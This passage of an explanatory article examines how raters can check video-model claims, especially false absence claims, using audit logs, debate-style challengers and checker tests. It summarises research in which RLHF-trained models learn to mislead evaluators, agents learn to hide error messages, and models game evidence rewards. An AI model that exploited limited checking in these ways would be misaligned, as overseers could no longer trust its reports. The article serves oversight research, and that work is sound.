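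A reviewer who skipped the "Boring" windows would miss 147 of the 278 windows that annotator A considered worth reviewing, including 42 of the 90 she gave high priority. Annotator B chose only 59 windows, but the percentages imply that roughly 25 of those were also labelled "Boring". The two annotators agreed on only 55 per cent of windows, since what deserves review depends on the person. People would probably agree more often on a factual question, such as whether someone is standing in a cage.

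The labels are more useful for choosing what to watch first. Annotator A gave high priority to 18 per cent of all windows, but to 60 per cent of the 25 scored as most unusual. At annotator B's threshold, a reviewer watching in random order finds about one relevant window in every 8.5, compared with one in every 3.4 among the top fifth. A rater who starts with the highest-scoring windows can therefore refute a false absence claim sooner, if the model gives the counterexample a high score. To confirm an absence claim, the rater still needs to know what the lowest-scoring windows contain.

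Overlapping windows in the timeline also make counts harder to check. OmniEye's windows overlap by five seconds so that an event at a boundary appears whole in at least one of them. A new window starts every 25 seconds, so about a fifth of all moments fall in two windows. Someone who added up the unloadings that begin in each window would get about 17 for 14 lorries, and would have to merge the duplicates before checking the total.

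### Records of what was examined

An absence claim is weaker if the model never received part of the footage, so a reliable record of what it received helps a rater. The sample log in Google's documentation numbers the model's loads without giving their times. OmniEye stores a record of every window with its start and end times. The length of the recording determines the number of windows (1,440 for ten hours), so a rater can check whether any are missing.

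OmniEye also makes later changes to these records detectable. It computes a hash for each record, a short code that changes if anything in the record changes. The hash covers the model's output, the window's number, the processing time, a hash of the video file and the hash of the previous record. If someone edits, deletes or reorders a record, the hashes no longer match, and the system can locate the break. Officers can correct a label, but the system keeps the original and records who changed it. Someone who could rewrite the whole database could also recompute the later hashes, so a copy of the last hash should be kept elsewhere.

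When an officer asks a question, OmniEye searches the stored descriptions for relevant windows. It may cite a window only after running the model on it again with the question included in the prompt, and it removes any other citations from the answer, along with the claims that depended on them. Keita and colleagues asked eight questions about each of two recordings, and all sixteen answers cited specific windows. They don't report how many answers were right.

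The system re-examines at most six windows for each question, which cover no more than three minutes, or half a per cent of the loading bay recording. An answer that nobody entered the cage would therefore rest almost entirely on descriptions the model wrote before the question was asked. Keita and colleagues note that such descriptions may leave out details needed to answer a later question. A description of a busy dock, for example, might not mention a man in the background stepping into the cage.

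The record also can't establish that the model interpreted its input correctly. The annotators marked 34 and 23 of the 500 windows as impossible to assess, mostly because something covered the camera, the view was off target or the picture was too dark. OmniEye's three labels don't include one for this, so these windows count as examined in the record. Seven of the 1,000 sampled files had no duration and produced no windows. The system logged them, so someone making a claim about the whole archive could at least state the exception.

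### Searching for counterexamples

A developer can also reward a second model for finding evidence against the first model's answer. A rater who receives a timestamp from this challenger can refute "nobody enters the storage cage" in seconds. If the model counts fourteen lorries and the challenger finds a fifteenth, one more clip is enough to show the undercount. For a claim about order, the challenger can look for an earlier moment when someone sets the alarm. NexSight already searches for counterexamples when checking its own reference answers.

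The general idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018). Two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each has a reason to point out the other's errors. The proposal depends on the assumption that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie".

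Irving and colleagues tried this with images of handwritten digits. They trained a judge model to recognise a digit from a few of its pixels. It was right 59.4 per cent of the time with six random pixels and 48.2 per cent with four. They then had two programs that could see the whole image take turns revealing pixels to the judge. The honest program argued for the correct digit and its opponent for a wrong one, and neither could misreport a pixel. The honest program won 88.9 per cent of the time with six pixels and 85.2 per cent with four, even though the opponent was counted as winning if any of the nine wrong digits fooled the judge. When the opponent didn't have to commit to a digit in advance, the honest program's win rate fell to 74.4 per cent with six pixels and 59.7 per cent with four.

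Most of the successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think this happened because the programs could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. To show that a 5 is not an 8, the honest program needed to reveal a blank pixel where an 8 would have a stroke, which the rules did not allow. This made it easier to lie when the evidence against the lie was something missing from the image.

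Debate can also make counts easier to refute. Irving and colleagues describe a method for a very large count in which one side gives the total for the whole range and for its first half. The other side points to the half with the wrong number, and they repeat this until they disagree about a single item. Suppose the model claims fourteen unloadings when there were thirteen. It has to commit to a number for each half of the recording, say eight and six, and the challenger disputes the six. After at most ten such steps, they disagree about a single minute in which the model claims an unloading begins. The rater watches that minute, sees no unloading begin and rejects the count.

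If the model has to give subtotals, its answer shows where the nonexistent fourteenth lorry was supposed to be, so the rater can refute the count without watching nearly the whole recording. The same method works for the total time the door is open, since two different totals must have different subtotals for at least one minute. A timeline already contains the necessary subtotals.

These savings depend on the challenger locating the error. If it finds nothing, how much the rater learns depends on how well the challenger searched. In the earlier example, someone enters the cage once in 200 of the 1,000 recordings. The model detects 140 of these visits and wrongly claims that nobody entered in the other 60 recordings, so it makes 860 absence claims in total. The challenger searches those 860 recordings and reports no false sightings.

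| Missed visits the challenger finds | Claims it leaves unchallenged | Share of those that are true |
|---|---|---|
| none of 60 | 860 | 93.0% |
| 30 of 60 | 830 | 96.4% |
| 54 of 60 | 806 | 99.3% |

Developers need to test the challenger on visits the first model actually missed. A second copy of the same model may find 70 per cent of all visits and still find few of these 60, because it tends to miss the same ones. A challenger with a strong incentive to find something will also submit doubtful clips, such as one of a driver leaning over the threshold. If a rater needs half a minute for each, checking ten such clips takes five minutes, which is little compared with ten hours of footage.

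Later experiments mostly compare debate with a simpler arrangement called consultancy, in which one model argues for an answer and a judge questions it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) used weaker models instead of human judges on tasks including mathematics, coding and multimodal reasoning. Debate gave better results than consultancy on every task when the consultant argued for a randomly chosen answer. Debate also gave better results than the judge answering alone when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, but elsewhere the results were mixed. A rater who hasn't watched the recording is in a similar position to that judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments with human judges in which many errors under consultancy occurred because the consultant obscured the relevant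 evidence.

Adhikari and Lapata (2025), in *Debating for Better Reasoning*, tested debate on questions about images. Four vision models debated in pairs, only on questions where they disagreed, and each defended the answer it had given. The judge was a language model that could not see the image. On their own, the models answered 30.7 to 55.0 per cent of these questions correctly. Judging accuracy was 46.5 to 59.9 per cent after consultancy and about 59 to 60 per cent after debate. The strongest model gained the least, and results got worse for some pairs in which one model was much more accurate than the other.

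Adhikari and Lapata acknowledge that a judge who can't see the image may believe an eloquent description of something that isn't in it. A rater with the recording can replay the disputed clip, so a false sighting should be easier to expose. But Adhikari and Lapata's debates start only when two models disagree, so if both miss the visitor to the cage, the false claim goes unchallenged. None of these experiments had a model search hours of footage for a counterexample, so the detection probabilities in the example above are hypothetical.

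### Weaker claims

Sometimes the quickest solution is for the model to claim less. The table gives weaker versions of four claims about the loading bay. The viewing times assume that the model supplies the relevant timestamps and that a still image takes two seconds to check.

| Original claim | Weaker claim | Viewing needed to confirm it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly fourteen lorries are unloaded. | At least fourteen lorries are unloaded. | fourteen clips | a fifteenth unloading |
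| Nobody enters the storage cage. | Nobody is visible in the cage in frames taken every five seconds. | 7,200 stills, or four hours | visits that fall between frames |
| The first locking comes before the first setting of the alarm. | A locking at 09:20:00 comes before a setting at 09:45:00. | two clips | an earlier setting |
| The door stands open for exactly two hours. | The door stands open for at least two hours. | two hours of footage | other times when it was open |

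These procedures save the most work on the count and the order claim. A rater would still need four hours to check the stills, which is a lot of work for a statement that allows a four-second visit. With one frame a minute, the rater could check the 600 stills in 20 minutes, but someone could then spend 50 seconds in the cage unseen. The claim about sampled frames also requires a reliable record of which frames the model received, such as OmniEye's. The manager may also remember only that the model saw nobody, and forget how few frames it received.

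A model can make claims that are easy to confirm but almost useless, such as "at least one lorry is unloaded" when someone needs the total. Kumar's verifier similarly passed the evasive answer about the character behind the rock because it checks only whether a claim is true of the frame. Irving and colleagues suggest that judges should reward a model for admitting ignorance only if it can defend that admission against an opponent. For the lorries, a developer could have two models compete to prove the higher minimum. If one supports "at least twelve" with twelve clips and the other supports "at least fourteen" with fourteen, the second wins. The competition raises the minimum as long as one of the models can find another unloading, but it never establishes a maximum.

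A model could also attach a probability to an absence claim. Irving and colleagues propose that debaters state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it was stated too confidently. Raters can't tell from a single recording whether "97 per cent likely that nobody enters" was well judged. They would have to check many such claims by watching a sample of the recordings in full.

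### Errors in automatic checkers

Most of these procedures use a model to check another model's claims, and such checkers have their own biases. In *Is Your Video Language Model a Reliable Judge?* (2025), the model Video-LLaVA scored nearly every answer close to 4, whatever aspect it was judging. A method in which several models debated the score was stricter, but not necessarily more accurate.

Weng and Huang (2026), in *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead*, show that a checker's test score can depend heavily on which false claims the test contains. They gave four mid-sized open models 400 videos with two statements about each. Each model had to choose the true statement, so random guessing would be right half the time. In one version, the false statement was that an event in the video never happened. In the other, the false statement included the event but changed a detail, such as whether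 some jars were fully visible when a phone first appeared.

A false denial is a false absence claim, like "nobody enters the storage cage" when somebody did. The table shows how often two of the models rejected the false denials.

| Model | Immediate verdict | Immediate verdict, no video | Verdict after written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 66.62% | 8.25% | 43.12% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 86.50% | 74.62% | 63.62% |

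Writing out their reasoning made each of these models worse at the task, and Qwen did worse than random guessing. The other two models declined by smaller amounts that could be due to chance. In a related analysis of 440 wrong answers that Qwen gave after reasoning, 396 concluded that the event never happened. In about nine cases out of ten, annotators found the evidence against the false statement in the frames the models received, so gaps between frames explain few of these errors. When Weng and Huang used simple artificial videos that showed each event clearly, reasoning made all four models better at rejecting false denials. When the models fail to find an event, they seem to reason that it never happened.

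InternVL's high score is also misleading. The model rejected about three-quarters of the false denials without seeing any video, which suggests that it is biased towards statements in which something happens. A checker that always rejected denials would score 100 per cent on this test, but would also reject every true claim that nobody entered the cage.

Other checkers may confirm the beginning and end of a sequence but overlook the middle. Weng and Huang tested six models on a version of the shell game, in which an object moves between covered cups, and on a similar task with switches. When a model could clearly use the video, it scored the true sequence above one with a wrong starting position 85 to 96 per cent of the time. This fell to 46 to 58 per cent, about as good as guessing, when the false sequence had the right start and end but a wrong middle. A checker with this weakness could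 approve a claim that a door stayed open from 04:10:00 to 05:00:00 even if someone closed it for ten minutes in between. In a harder version of the task, a model had to judge two videos correctly, with the same two sequences to choose from but opposite answers. Written reasoning raised three of four models from under 10 per cent to between 70 and 100 per cent on this version.

Choosing a checker on the wrong test lowers accuracy. The model with the best score against false denials would be right about 54 per cent of the time on changed details, compared with 63 per cent for a model chosen on changed details. Weng and Huang also had the checkers pick the best of five answers from another model. The first answer was right 44 per cent of the time. The checker chosen on denials raised this to about 48 per cent, and the one chosen on details to about 53 per cent. In a sample of 100 wrong answers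 from that model, 73 got the content wrong and only three denied an event, so the test on details was closer to the errors the checker had to catch.

For the loading bay, the relevant errors are missing a visit, an unloading or a change in the door. A developer would have to test the checker on recordings that contain these events and on similar recordings that don't, because a test with only false absence claims can't measure how often the checker rejects true ones.

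## What unequal checking does to training feedback

When a developer trains a model on raters' verdicts, the model is rewarded for every false claim the raters accept. Raters catch some kinds of false claim far more often than others, so training discourages some kinds of mistake much less than others. The calculations below use assumed numbers to show how large the difference could be.

### Accepting whatever nobody refutes

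Suppose a rater accepts a claim unless they find evidence against it. The model gets 1 point for each accepted claim and 0 for each rejected one. If the rater detects a false claim with probability d, the model gets 1 − d points for it on average.

One false claim in the model's output is that a forklift hits a rack at 03:12:40. The rater looks at that moment and notices the error 95 per cent of the time, so the claim receives an average reward of 0.05. Another false claim is that nobody enters the storage cage, when someone enters once for a minute. The rater watches a random tenth of the footage, so the chance of catching this error, d, is 0.1. The claim receives an average reward of 0.9, eighteen times as much as the false collision.

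Because raters are unlikely to catch a false claim of absence, the model also gains little from searching. In the earlier example, someone enters the cage once in each of 200 recordings out of 1,000. A model that always claims absence is right 800 times, and raters accept 980 of its answers. A model that finds 140 of the visits and reports them with correct timestamps is right 940 times, and raters accept 994 of its answers. Searching corrects 140 answers but gets only 14 more accepted. If raters wrongly reject one true sighting in ten, perhaps because the clip is dark, that gain disappears.

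Unequal checking especially discourages the model from reporting doubtful sightings. Suppose the model detects a shape in the cage that is a person with probability q, and nobody else enters. Reporting a visit earns 1 − 0.95(1 − q) on average, while claiming absence earns 1 − 0.1q. Reporting earns more only if q is above about 0.9. If raters caught both kinds of error equally often, the threshold would be 0.5.

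Group-based training can fail entirely to distinguish true answers from false ones. Suppose four of eight answers report the visit, four deny it, and one rater checks them all against the same random hour. In 90 per cent of such groups, the rater doesn't see the visitor and gives all eight answers the same score, so training doesn't favour the true ones.

True claims still earn slightly more than false ones under these assumptions, so a very large number of verdicts would favour true claims. But the margin is only 0.1 points for the claim about the cage, and any preference raters have for short or confident answers could outweigh it. Collecting more verdicts of the same kind makes the margin easier to measure but not larger.

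### Rejecting whatever nobody confirms

A stricter rater accepts a claim only after confirming it. The table compares the two policies for a rater who watches any clips the model cites and a random hour of the video. Each collision, visit or unloading fits within one minute, and the rater makes mistakes only on the timestamped collision.

| Claim | Chance that a lenient rater accepts it when false | Chance that a strict rater accepts it when true |
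|---|---|---|
| A forklift hits a rack at 03:12:40. | 5% | 95% |
| A forklift hits a rack at some point. | 100% | 10% |
| Nobody enters the storage cage. | 90% | 0% |
| Exactly fourteen lorries are unloaded, with fourteen correct timestamps. | 90% | 0% |

The lenient policy rewards leaving out timestamps, because a false claim of a collision gets a full point if it has no timestamp. A developer can prevent this by requiring a timestamp for every existence claim, but can't do the same for absence claims, which have no timestamp.

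When nobody enters the cage, the strict policy gives no reward for saying so but a reward of 0.05 for reporting a visitor at an invented time, because the rater occasionally accepts a bad clip. The policy also creates an incentive to avoid absence claims altogether and to replace exact counts with minimums, even when the manager needs to know whether anyone went in.

Partial credit doesn't help much. Suppose the rater scores an absence claim s, between 0 and 1, after finding no visitor, and 0 after finding one. A true claim gets s and a false one gets (1 − d)s on average, where d is the chance that the rater finds a visitor who is there. The difference is ds, which can't exceed d.

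A large penalty for refuted claims looks more promising, but some group-based methods cancel it. If a refuted absence claim lost 8.5 points, false ones would earn 0.9 − 0.85 = 0.05 on average, the same as the false collision claim. *ATTEST* (Chaubey, Guo and colleagues, 2026) starts from the standard version of these methods, which subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the spread of the scores. If every answer in a group is either accepted or refuted, the adjusted scores are practically the same whether a refuted claim loses one point or a hundred.

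### Feedback from people who see only part of what happened

Training on people's judgements in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses RLHF when the evaluator sees only part of what an AI system did. In the paper's mathematical model, the evaluator forms a belief about the rest and tends to prefer whichever of two outcomes seems better under that belief. Standard training treats this preference as if the evaluator had seen everything. With unlimited data, it therefore selects the behaviour that looks best to the evaluator, which may not be the best behaviour.

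Let G be the true value of an outcome and G_obs the value the evaluator would expect from the visible part. The overestimation error is G_obs − G when this is positive, and the underestimation error is G − G_obs when that is positive. Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two failures, each relative to the truly best behaviour:

- **Deceptive inflation** makes the outcome look better while increasing the average overestimation error.
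- **Overjustification** reduces the average underestimation error but makes the true outcome worse.

They prove that training produces at least one of these failures if the behaviour that looks best is not truly the best and the truly best behaviour does not look best. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. Neither definition requires the system to intend to deceive.

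In the first example, a software agent installs a program and can hide any error messages. The evaluator sees only a log, and an empty log could mean the agent never tried or that it failed and hid the error. If the evaluator is not suspicious enough, training teaches the agent to hide errors. In the second example, a successful installation normally leaves no message. An evaluator who is too suspicious assumes the agent skipped the installation, so training favours a long, detailed log that the evaluator would rather not read.

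The unwatched nine hours of the loading bay recording are like the empty log. A trusting rater rewards a false claim that nobody entered the cage, which is deceptive inflation. A suspicious rater may reward an answer padded with hundreds of images of an empty cage, which the manager doesn't want. The parallel is imperfect because Lang and colleagues leave out the case in which the system itself tells the evaluator what happened, as a video model does when it answers. Their assumption that the same events always look the same also fails when a rater picks minutes at random.

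Lang and colleagues then tried a training method that accounts for the evaluator's limited view. They tested it in four small simulated cases based on the two examples. Ordinary training never found the best behaviour, while the adjusted method found it in three cases, though they consider one of those successes luck. In the fourth case, the evaluator's choices fit more than one set of values, and the agent still learned to hide errors.

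To use the adjusted method, a developer needs to know what the evaluator believed. Lang and colleagues described this as a probability for every possible sequence of events, which nobody could write down for a real task. In a theoretical paper, *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) replace these probabilities with a list of features, such as whether a robot hand grasped a ball. In an earlier experiment that they cite, evaluators watching a video sometimes approved of a hand that was only in front of the ball. If the developer knows the evaluators believed the hand had grasped the ball, their approval can count in favour of grasping rather than hovering. Lang and Forré also show that an approximate model of these beliefs can be enough under certain conditions, and suggest building one from a large AI model.

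For the loading bay, this would mean treating an approval as a verdict on the watched hour only. The developer would then not count it as proof that the cage stayed empty, but still wouldn't know which of the approved claims were false. Raters already prefer correct answers to wrong ones, but they don't know what happened in the other nine hours.

### Experts who correct machine-written descriptions

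In *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, Cen, Li and colleagues (2026) collected detailed human feedback on about 4,000 short videos with a procedure they call CHAI. A model drafts a description, a trained expert writes a critique explaining what is wrong and how to fix it, and the model revises the text. The expert adjusts the critique until the description is accurate, and a reviewer then checks the result. Each video gets separate descriptions of its subjects, scene, motion, spatial relations and camera work.

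These took between two and five minutes each, or 15 minutes in total for a clip of about six seconds. At that rate, ten hours of footage would take 1,500 hours. Checking a single claim would take far less time, because most of the 15 minutes goes into describing everything in about 400 words, but the experts could examine each clip closely.

Cen and colleagues trained an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on the experts' critiques and tested whether it preferred the corrected description to the first draft. Random guessing would score 50 per cent on this test. Cen and colleagues also repeated the training with critiques that Gemini 2.5 Pro had damaged in controlled ways.

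| Critiques used in training | Preferred the corrected description |
|---|---|
| experts' critiques, after a second quality check | 89.8% |
| experts' critiques, before that check | 73.1% |
| errors identified but no fix given | 67.2% |
| written by Gemini 2.5 Pro with access to the video | 62.0% |
| one necessary correction removed | 56.6% |
| a wrong correction inserted | 47.1% |

Removing a necessary correction has the same effect as a rater missing a counterexample, and the trained model lost most of its advantage over guessing as a result. Real raters could do less damage, since they wouldn't miss something in every faulty description. The test also came from the same experts as the training data, so part of the 89.8 per cent may reflect the style of their corrections.

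A rater could use the same method on hours of footage for errors with a known location. "The forklift at 03:12:40 stops short of the rack" is an accurate, constructive critique, and a second person can check it in half a minute. It is harder to confirm that no errors have been missed. When a description has no errors, the training data contain the sentence "The caption is accurate and requires no edits." An expert can establish that for a six-second clip by watching it several times. A rater who has watched only one hour of a ten-hour video and found no error would write the same sentence, and training would treat the two verdicts alike.

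The bonus system has a similar weakness. Annotators earn extra if reviewers find few errors, and reviewers earn more for correcting a careless annotator. This works when the reviewer can watch the whole clip. If the reviewer watches a random hour of a ten-hour recording, an annotator who overlooked the only visit to the cage would still pass nine times out of ten.

Expertise is expensive even for short clips. From more than 600 applicants, Cen and colleagues ended up with about 20 critique writers and about eight reviewers. A new annotator typically needed one and a half to three months of paid training. Cen and colleagues describe this training as their largest cost and the main reason they stopped at about 4,000 videos.

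### Rewards for cited clips

A developer can reduce the human work by having a second model score the evidence. In *Decoupling Perception from Reasoning for Hallucination-Resistant Video Understanding*, Pu, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a model to list what it has found before it answers. Each item has a start time, an end time and a description. An evaluator model receives the matching clip and estimates the probability that the clip supports the description. The model being trained receives a separate reward if another model can reproduce its answer from the question and the list, without the video.

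The simplest way to score a list is to average the support for its items, but Pu and colleagues found that the model could raise its score by listing only its highest-confidence evidence. The lists became shorter during training, so Pu and colleagues instead divided the total support by the larger of n, the number of items, and 0.6 + 0.8n. The table shows the effect of this change for assumed support values.

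| Support for each item | Plain average | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.68 |
| 0.95, 0.80, 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 0.95, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

Under the adjusted formula, three items score better than one. From the third item onwards, however, the score is a plain average again, so a model that has found thirteen clear unloadings loses some of this reward if it cites a doubtful fourteenth. Pu and colleagues trained on questions with known answers and rewarded a correct answer at least five times as much as perfect evidence. The reward for a correct answer would normally outweigh the loss, but it can be given only when the answer is known.

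This kind of reward suits claims that a model can support by pointing to a clip. A clip of a forklift hitting a rack supports the collision claim, and if the model invents a collision, the evaluator should reject any clip it cites. An absence claim with no clips earns no evidence reward, even if it is true. If the model cites three clips of an empty cage, each description is accurate, and a model that reads only those descriptions may well conclude that nobody entered. The answer can then earn nearly all of both rewards whether or not someone entered at another time. In the original training, the evidence reward counted only when the answer was mostly correct, but that safeguard again requires a known answer.

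The evaluator's training has the same limitation. Pu and colleagues taught it to recognise wrong attributes, quantities, actions, combinations of details and sequences of events, but not events that the description leaves out. The evidence reward alone encouraged cautious lists and didn't make the video model more capable. With the other rewards added, the method raised a mid-sized model's average score across seven tests from 38.8 to 45.1.

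Chaubey and colleagues tested a different approach on audio recordings of up to five minutes, after finding that models reported more nonexistent sounds in longer clips. They silence random stretches of a recording and run the model again. If the model still reports an event at a time that has been silenced, the report can't have come from the audio, and they reduce the answer's reward. This helps against invented events but not against false absence claims, since removing a visitor from the footage makes "nobody enters" more plausible.

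For absence claims, a developer could also train the model on the staged visits suggested earlier as a test. The model would lose points for claiming that nobody had entered. Visits edited into existing recordings would have to look natural, or the model might learn to detect the editing instead of the visitor.

### Whether models learn to exploit limited checking

The video studies above weren't designed to test whether training shifts a model towards claims that raters can't check. The study by Pu and colleagues comes closest, because their model learned to cite less evidence, but the judge was another model and the change was in the length of the evidence list.

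The closest evidence from human evaluators comes from text. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small language models with ordinary reward methods and had people judge the answers before and after training. In one task, 35 evaluators had three minutes to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. They had the passage, but passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, so few evaluators could have read one carefully in that time. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a computer program was correct. The table shows how often both groups accepted wrong answers.

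| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| passages, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| passages, reward based on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| programs, reward based on two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After the models' training, evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. The evaluators put in at least as much effort as before. When Wen and colleagues trained models on the correct answers instead, the models misled people far less often, so the flawed reward probably caused the misleading answers.

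In the programming task, evaluators judged programs largely by running a few simple tests, which is like checking a sample of a recording. The training reward also depended on passing two simple tests. Wrong programs from the trained model could pass all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote, while wrong programs from the original model typically failed the first. Training made the programs more reliable on the inputs people tend to try, without making them correct overall. A video model could similarly become accurate in the parts of a recording that raters usually watch, such as the beginning.

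Training lowered the detection probability, as used in the derivation above, from 0.59 to 0.35 on the first passage task, so the 0.95 assumed for a timestamped collision might also fall. A model could learn to cite moments when the forklift blocks the view of the rack, and raters could become worse at rejecting false collisions. People may also skip the check, as many participants did in the video experiment by Møller and colleagues.

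Wen and colleagues found that errors became more convincing, but they kept the form of the answer fixed, so they couldn't test whether models switch to a different kind of claim. A developer could test this by training two copies of a video model on the same questions, one with verdicts from raters who watch a tenth of each recording and the other with verdicts based on complete annotations. If the first copy made more false absence claims on new recordings, limited checking would be the likely cause. Counting all absence claims wouldn't be enough, because many of them may be true.

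### Spending the same hours on fewer recordings

With ten hours to check ten-hour recordings, raters can watch one random hour of each of ten recordings, or all of one. Suppose someone enters the cage once in two of every ten recordings, and the model always outputs the claim that nobody does. Either way, raters catch an average of one false claim per 50 hours of viewing. But if they watch only an hour of each recording, they approve an average of nine false claims for every one they catch. If they watch whole recordings and miss nothing, they approve no false claims, so their approval confirms that nobody entered the cage.

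The second plan yields only a tenth as many verdicts, which may be too few to train a reward model. Lang and colleagues mention a compromise from other work, which combines a few labor-intensive evaluations based on full information with many easier ones based on partial information. For video, raters could watch only part of the video to check timestamped claims, and watch all of it to check absence claims and exact counts.

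The fully watched recordings could also help find bad verdicts among the others. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much each training verdict worsens a reward model's performance on a small trusted set. The researchers applied this method to existing human judgements about text, looking for raters who favoured long or flattering answers. People re-examined 100 of the flagged verdicts and judged 47 of them wrong. Re-examining a text judgement takes minutes, but settling a flagged verdict about the storage cage could take another ten hours.
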